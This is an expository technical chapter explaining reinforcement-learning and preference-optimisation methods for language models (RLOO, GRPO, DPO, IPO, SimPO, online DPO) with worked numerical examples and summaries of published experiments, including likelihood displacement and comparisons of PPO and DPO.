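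REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) gets a better baseline by drawing k responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other k − 1. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because a response's own reward is not included in its baseline. Suppose four draws give A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. The baseline for C is 1/3, so its advantage is about 1.67. The advantage is about 0.33 for B and −1 for each A.

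Every token in a response now has the same advantage, so a harmless phrase in a bad answer gets the same downward push as the error beside it. But the phrase also appears in good answers, where it gets an upward push, and over many samples these pushes roughly cancel. The method replaces the value network's token-by-token estimates with additional samples.

This trade improved results in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. They first varied λ within PPO and found that reward rose steadily as λ increased to 1, the setting that relies least on the value network. They then compared complete methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a reference. RLOO with four samples won 77.9% of comparisons, REINFORCE with a running-average baseline 70.7%, and PPO 67.6%. On a dialogue task with a Llama model, RLOO beat PPO by 64.1% to 32.0%. That gap probably exaggerates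 the difference between the algorithms. The PPO model's answers averaged only 17 tokens, against 61 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the four draws above, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. With 64 samples per question, it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. That run updated the policy only once per batch, so the ratio was still 1 at each update and clipping had no effect.

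Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and the RLHF Book shows that its advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

GRPO spread quickly. DeepSeek used it for its much larger V3 model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), and it is now common for learned rewards as well as for checkable problems. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The last stage is RLHF, which uses GRPO on 75,815 prompts to optimise the score from an openly available reward model, minus a penalty for excessive length. The team preferred this to an offline method such as DPO so that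 the reward would be applied to the policy's own responses. This stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

Reliable group comparisons need many samples. In the reasoning and coding stages, Chang and colleagues drew 16 or 64 responses per prompt and between 4,096 and 8,192 per training step.

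### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

All these estimators learn from differences between the rewards of sampled responses. If the reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it ranks them perfectly, but the policy gradient is a hundred times smaller than with scores of 0, 1 and 2. A higher learning rate could compensate if the scores were equally compressed everywhere. It helps less when the reward model gives clearly different scores to responses the policy hardly ever produces, but nearly equal scores to the ones it does produce.

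In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem using reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

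Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, using ordinary sampled gradients and a strong existing reward model as a proxy for true reward. Five other reward models, trained on different mixtures of data, ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. The researchers made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training.

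The perfectly accurate model had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with up to 0.63 for the others, and training on it raised true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, even training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26, raised it more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, but the deliberately flattened model strongly influenced that result, and the comparison covers only a handful of reward models. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

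Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In a second set of experiments, which used public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, since the same reward model can separate one language model's typical responses well and another's badly. Developers therefore cannot choose a reward model by accuracy alone.

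The Amazon team may have seen this happen. Of the three prompt collections they tried, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the scores of its recorded good and bad responses, yet the reward rose slowly when the policy trained on its prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute the slow rise to the reward model's difficulty in scoring complex instructions reliably. Low variance among the policy's own responses would also slow the rise, and the gap between recorded responses doesn't show whether that variance is low.

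GRPO partly counteracts low variance by dividing by the standard deviation, which turns scores such as 0.50 and 0.51 into advantages of −1 and 1. This helps if the gap reflects a real difference in quality, but it enlarges the reward model's errors just as much. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together the scores are.

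## How DPO trains without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy toward the tilted distribution π* by using the policy's own probabilities as a reward model and fitting them to the preference labels. This turns preference training into a classification problem.

### Deriving the loss

The formula for the tilted distribution gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction, to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

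r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. Adding log Z, which is 0.56, to each recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

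For C against A, the difference is 1.44 + 0.56 = 2, so the predicted probability is 0.88, the same as the rewards themselves would give. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and makes the observed labels as likely as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

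This is the usual reward-model loss, with the implicit reward r̂ = β log(π_θ/π_ref) replacing a network's score. The implicit reward can still represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every set of equivalent rewards contains one of this form, the one with Z(x) = 1. In the example, that reward's values are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44.

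### What an update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The σ term is the pair's weight, which sets the strength of the push. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, the weight is 0.12 if the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

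The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model's, so a small weight doesn't mean that the model is now more likely to produce the preferred response than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 100 times the probability of the preferred one, and training cuts that factor to 10. At β = 0.1, the preferred response now leads by 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 in implicit reward and the weight has fallen to 0.44, but the model is still ten times as likely to produce the rejected response.

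### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. In the first, models completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Since PPO and DPO have the same objective, this suggests DPO optimised it better.

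On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when the prompt asked only for the better summary, and 54% when it also asked about concision. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

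In the dialogue task, DPO did as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling, which Rafailov and colleagues used as a rough substitute for PPO. The experiment provides little evidence about PPO itself, because the only PPO model tested was a public one that did no better than its base model.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) gives conditions under which both methods reach π*. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there must be unlimited data on pairs sampled from the reference model. The reward network must be able to represent the true reward, and the policy network must be able to represent π*. Each method must also minimise its loss exactly.

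If only the policy network is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy that the network can represent, while DPO may not. If only the reward network is too limited, DPO has the advantage, since it doesn't use one. If both are too limited, either method can perform better.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how a limited policy can go wrong even with unlimited clean data. They prove that DPO picks the implicit reward that best fits the observed comparisons, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter θ sets the policy's probabilities for them in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

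If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to fit them, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 10, θ rises to about 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.97. RLHF would lower θ and raise the average reward. A real network has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses than parameters, so the same misfit can occur in milder form.

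With limited data, DPO can also be less accurate than methods that train a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity achieves roughly (k log d)/n. If only five of 1,000 features matter, those rates are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants.

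### A disputed extra condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation hides another assumption, which is that π* gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this requires

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

The three-response example violates the condition at β = 1. C has the higher reward, but the reference model makes A 14 times as likely as C, and π* still gives A 40% and C 21%. At β = 0.5, the condition holds for this pair. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the preference pairs they used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct violated it at β = 0.1. The reward term on the right averaged 0.20, while the log-ratio on the left had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably comes from length, since every extra token lowers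 a response's probability.

They claim the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair. When it fails, DPO can reduce its loss while the model still favours the rejected response. The gradient weakens as the model improves on its reference, so training may stall before the model stops favouring that response.

The "if and only if" is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of labellers choose C over A and 12% choose A. With enough labels, the opposing pushes from these two groups balance when C leads by 2 in implicit reward. This matches the ratio in π* exactly, even though π* favours A. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution is valid in every case. They attribute the divergence to the loss, which keeps falling as y_w gains on y_l. That is true when each pair has only one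 label, as is common in practice, but a sufficiently flexible model would then overshoot π* on every pair, whether or not the condition holds. They also acknowledge that favouring the rejected response can be RLHF's correct trade-off between reward and KL divergence. It is a failure only if the developer wants the model itself to rank every pair correctly.

Their correction, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the σ of the DPO loss, so the preferred response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected one's by more before the gradient shrinks. With the ordinary reference model, CPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 25.1% to 26.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%.

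Yang and colleagues then damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses in 20% to 40% of the data. DPO's length-controlled win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was 8 to 12 points higher. The correction therefore seems most useful when the reference model is poor.

### A loss that constrains only a difference

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start with a probability of 0.02, and training moves them to 0.01 and 0.001. Their log-ratios are log 0.5 = −0.69 and log 0.05 = −3.00, a difference of 2.30. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(0.23) = 0.585, even though the preferred response has become half as likely. The loss would be the same if the probabilities had ended at 0.1 and 0.01.

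In the first case, 2.9 percentage points of probability move from the pair to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on which responses gain it. PPO would eventually sample and score those responses, but DPO on recorded pairs never does.

The probability of the preferred responses can fall during DPO training, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses towards zero. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases.

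Razin and colleagues first tested the simplest case by training a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. In every run, the probability of the preferred answer fell by at least 21 percentage points at some stage. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, and much of that probability moved to variants of the same word with different spacing or capitals. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose the most.

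### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement in these one-word tests comes from shared parameters. If every answer had its own adjustable logit, a DPO step would raise one logit and lower the other by the same amount, which would always make the preferred answer more likely. In a language model, each token's logit is the inner product of a vector for that token and a hidden vector that encodes the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Razin and colleagues show that other tokens gain probability to the extent that their vectors point in that direction.

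Here is an invented example with two-dimensional token vectors, in which the first number represents negation and the second emphasis. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), because the two words share the negation. Moving the hidden vector two units in that direction, with the token vectors fixed, has this effect:

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
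|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 85% | −2 | 69% |
| Never | (1, 2) | 10% | −4 | 1% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | 5% | 0 | 30% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. They sum the vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, this score ranked the subsets in the exact order of how much displacement they caused. Edit distance, a measure of how much the wording differs, did not predict displacement. Training on the least similar pairs made the preferred responses more likely.

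In a safety test, displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most such prompts, sampled two responses per prompt, and trained the models to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

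Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The models had generated these pairs themselves, so the failure doesn't depend on using another model's text.

Long responses lose probability in a second way. Once two responses diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so the update that lowers a rejected token's probability is no longer offset by an opposite update to the same next-token distribution. Suppose three candidate tokens at one position have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the rejected response contains the third. If a gradient step of size one on the logits lowers that token's log-probability, the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains probability, while the second loses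 about half of its own even though the preference label did not concern it.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that DPO makes rejected responses unlikely in its later stages. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore proposes weakening the push on a rejected response once it becomes very unlikely.

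DPO can still improve a model's answers because the loss of probability is spread very unevenly across tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured the log-ratio of every token after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most values lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. A single token at −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens have barely changed. Im and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the pair's total length-normalised probability near its starting value. This reduced displacement and raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms.

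Displacement is more dangerous where few responses are acceptable, as in mathematics, because probability shifted away from a correct solution is unlikely to land on another correct one by chance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

### Which preferences the model learns first

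DPO also learns some preferences faster than others. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether they would make a given statement. For each behaviour, such as agreeableness, the preferred answer was "Yes" for 500 statements and "No" for another 500. Im and Li call a behaviour more distinguishable when the model's hidden vectors for the two groups of statements are further apart on average.

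For training that changes only the final layer, they show that the first update is proportional to the difference between the two group averages. If a developer trains several behaviours together, the update follows the mean of their difference vectors. Each behaviour then improves in proportion to the inner product of its own vector with that mean, regardless of how important it is to the developer. For example, if two behaviours have difference vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (2, 0.5) and the inner products are 8 and 0.5, so the first behaviour initially improves 16 times as fast as the second.

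The loss also fell faster for more distinguishable behaviours when Im and Li trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. DPO pushed the two groups further apart, which made the training easier to reverse. When they flipped the labels, models already trained with DPO learned the opposite behaviour faster than base models did. These results come mainly from one-word answers and one pass through the data. Im and Li expect a similar effect in reinforcement learning but did not test it.

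### IPO, SimPO and online DPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses DPO's lack of a stopping point. If every label on a pair agrees, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio difference grows, however large β is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO can therefore end up with a policy that always gives the same response. IPO instead maximises the average probability of winning against a fixed policy, minus the KL penalty, and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and 1/(2β), so at β = 0.1 it pulls the difference towards 5 from either side. IPO still constrains only a difference, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with it too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds that a pair can reach zero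 IPO loss and remain in the wrong order if the reference model favoured the rejected response strongly enough.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) needs no reference model and reduces the influence of response length. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the current model and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. Because it has no reference model, its target is no longer the tilted distribution. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the length-controlled win rates were 20.4% for IPO, 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO.

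Online DPO keeps the original loss but replaces old data with new pairs, repeatedly sampled from the current model or from a distribution based on it. A judge labels these pairs, so the data reflect the model's current mistakes. Training then again requires extra computation for sampling. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can still do worse than RLHF when the policy network cannot represent π*.

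## Why judging fresh samples works better than fitting recorded answers

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

A demonstration gives a model one answer to copy, while a comparison also gives it an answer to avoid. People can also often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. Perfect imitation would score 50%, so the smaller model must have learned something it could not have learned from the references alone.

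Labellers gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter version, 23% of the reference summaries and 20% of the summaries from an imitation-trained model of the same size. The summaries improved most in how much of a post's important content they included. Differences in length explain about a third of the larger model's lead over imitation. People also preferred summaries from a model optimised for the learned reward to those from one optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

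Ouyang and colleagues extended these findings to general instructions with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These figures combine the effects of training on demonstrations and on comparisons. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a supervised baseline fine-tuned only on demonstrations, which better isolates the effect of the comparisons.

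When an answer was supposed to rely only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as those who had. PPO training lowered scores on some public benchmarks, but mixing in updates on pretraining text reversed most of the drop.

Both projects trained a reward model and then ran PPO on fresh samples. Their results therefore show that comparisons are useful, but not whether the reward model and the fresh samples were necessary.

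### Why the extra stage should not help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why this two-stage route should beat fitting the policy to the pairs directly. A reward model contains no information beyond its training pairs and its starting checkpoint, and DPO has access to both. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can lose information but never add any. Fresh samples add no human judgments either, because the reward model labels them.

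Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it can provably produce exactly the same policy as fitting the policy directly. Any policy defines a reward for each response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens. If the reward model can represent all the rewards that policies define this way, and no others, then fitting the reward model and fitting the policy are the same maximum-likelihood problem. Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward then recovers the policy that direct fitting would have found.

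Unlike the conditions given by Shi and colleagues, this result does not need unlimited data, but it does assume exact optimisation and, when there is a reference model, a policy network that can represent the ideal solution. The matching condition is fairly realistic, since developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy.

Sampling without a judge can add nothing. SPIN, for example, treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning, because the push away from the model's samples averages to zero. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for the same reason.

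### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the routes differ in practice by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same human preference pairs. They used the DPO loss for both routes to avoid comparing two loss functions. The offline route applied this loss to the recorded pairs. For the online route, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair.

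GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 test prompts. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
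| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With equal numbers of gradient steps, judging fresh samples beat fitting the recorded pairs by about six points at both model sizes. Training with the reward model also improved the smaller policy after offline DPO on the same pairs, raising its win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%, while a second pass over the recorded pairs reached only 52.2%. Online training also did better on the training objective itself, which combines fit to the human labels with the KL penalty, so the advantage did not depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

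The size of the advantage is less certain. A win rate measured on 600 prompts has a standard error of about two points, and the paper's first version reports a gap of 10 to 12 points in a related experiment that varied the amount of data. The researchers also drew all the "online" samples once, from the starting policy, instead of resampling as the policy changed. The experiment therefore tests fresh samples with reward-model labels, but not whatever PPO gains from continual resampling.

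### Five explanations and their tests

One explanation is that feedback on the model's own responses is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues answer this with the information argument, adding that one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without any samples. An ideal learner therefore doesn't need samples, but they may still help a real one, which can make only a limited number of updates and must choose which responses to use for them.

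Fresh samples might instead help by keeping the policy close to the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO controls the KL divergence less reliably than RLHF does. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and SimPO performs well without a reference model. Their own offline and online runs also shared the same form of regularisation.

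A third possibility is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Both routes used the same loss, so the advantage would have to come from the data. Redundant examples might make a solution easier to find, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

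Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when the training data was less varied. The human pairs came from many different systems, and reward models might also make better use of such varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO reached a 56.8% win rate on this dataset, and adding a round of online DPO raised it to 65.2%.

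The evidence supported the last of the five explanations, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. For the 1.4-billion-parameter models, the likelihood of held-out human choices was 0.593 under the ordinary reward model, 0.567 under a policy trained on the pairs without a reference model, and 0.526 under DPO's implicit reward (0.5 is chance). The order was the same when each model chose the best of up to 25 samples. But the held-out pairs resembled the training pairs, so the reward model was already better on familiar material, and that advantage still needed an explanation.

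### A judge that is simpler than the writer

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. For example, the rule for checking that a path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than the rule for choosing which way to turn at every junction. Computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and they call this difference a generation-verification gap.

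In a language model, the difficulty lies in the next-token probabilities, which must take account of everything that could follow. Suppose there are four possible responses of two tokens each. The two that begin with P have rewards of 2 and 0, and the two that begin with Q both have a reward of 1. With β = 1 and a reference model that makes all four equally likely, the ideal policy begins with P with probability

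(e² + e⁰) / (e² + e⁰ + e¹ + e¹) = 0.61

A reward model only has to score finished responses, while DPO has to learn the 0.61, which depends on the rewards of all four responses. For a 50-token summary, the corresponding sum has too many terms to list. DPO's implicit reward removes the need for a separate reward network, but the policy's parameters still have to encode these sums.

This matters if neural networks, even large ones, need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Considerable evidence suggests that they do, although there is no agreed explanation. If this holds here, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the recorded pairs but are not optimal for any simple reward. Both methods have the same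 information from the pairs, but RLHF has fewer policies to choose from.

Swamy and colleagues tested this by varying the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately. Reward models with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as reward models of the policy's own size. Larger reward models did not improve selection for a small policy, but a larger policy raised the win rate. These results fit the idea of a simple judge, but they would also fit noisy labels limiting every reward model equally, whatever its size.

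If this explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was the word overlap with a hidden human summary. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training left the overlap score essentially unchanged, moving it from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

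Both tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. When responses are only two words long, recorded pairs cover a much larger share of the plausible ones, so an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. In the hidden-summary test, the reward model had no access to what determined the score, and labels from a poor reward model would help little under any theory. Swamy and colleagues say their hypothesis has the least evidence against it, but that the other factors are hard to rule out. All their experiments used summarisation and Pythia models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

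### Coverage of the possible responses

Song and colleagues start from a different weakness of recorded data. They bound how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one on the KL-penalised objective. Up to a constant, the bound is

C × √ε

where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, and C is the largest factor by which a policy under consideration could raise the probability of any response above its reference value. C converts an average error on typical responses into a worst-case error on the responses that the new policy prefers.

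For DPO, the factor C must cover every possible policy. In the three-response example it is 20, because a policy could always give response C, which the reference model produces 5% of the time. RLHF needs to consider only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, that limit is 2R/β. In the example, the target policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.25 nats, and the largest factor among policies within that divergence is about 5.3. Real language models give some responses almost no probability, so DPO's factor is extremely large. RLHF's factor is never larger than DPO's, but it can still be large.

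The difference arises because RLHF measures divergence from the reference model on the policy's own samples, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the recorded responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. The reference model splits its probability equally between two responses and gives a third none. In the only recorded comparison, the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response 10%, the second nothing and the third 90% minimises the DPO loss. RLHF rules out that policy because its KL penalty would be infinite.

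These proofs show that bad solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. The infinite penalty is also an idealisation. Likelihood displacement is the milder form of this problem seen in practice.

Displacement can even help. Song and colleagues describe three responses with feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose logits are linear in the features. The policy starts with all three responses equally likely. Suppose the recorded pairs contain only the first two responses, and the second always wins. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. Once each response's logit is one higher than the previous response's, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response has become less likely, and only the unseen third response has become more likely. If the second feature measures quality, the model has correctly extrapolated to an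 answer better than any in the data. Otherwise, nothing in the recorded pairs will correct the mistake.

Song and colleagues developed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to test how much fresh samples help without a judge. It applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and calculates a KL penalty on new, unlabelled samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also cut the smaller model's KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 model from 28.4% to 30.7%. PPO still achieved higher win rates on the summaries, so controlling the divergence recovers only part of the advantage of online training.

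The coverage account and the simple-judge account complement each other. Song and colleagues assume that both methods learn the reward equally accurately, which leaves C as the only difference. Swamy and colleagues report held-out likelihoods that suggest DPO's reward is also less accurate, which would make ε larger and put DPO at a disadvantage in both parts of the bound.

### PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code

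Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on harder tasks. They also tested iterated DPO, a form of online DPO in which a reward model or a program labels each round of new responses. On a dialogue dataset with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. If each tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56% against DPO and 54% against iterated DPO.

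The differences were larger on the other tasks. SafeRLHF contains labels for both safety and helpfulness. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems with test cases. Their scores below are the percentages of problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved, given five attempts per problem on APPS and ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples on CodeContests.

| | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
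|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

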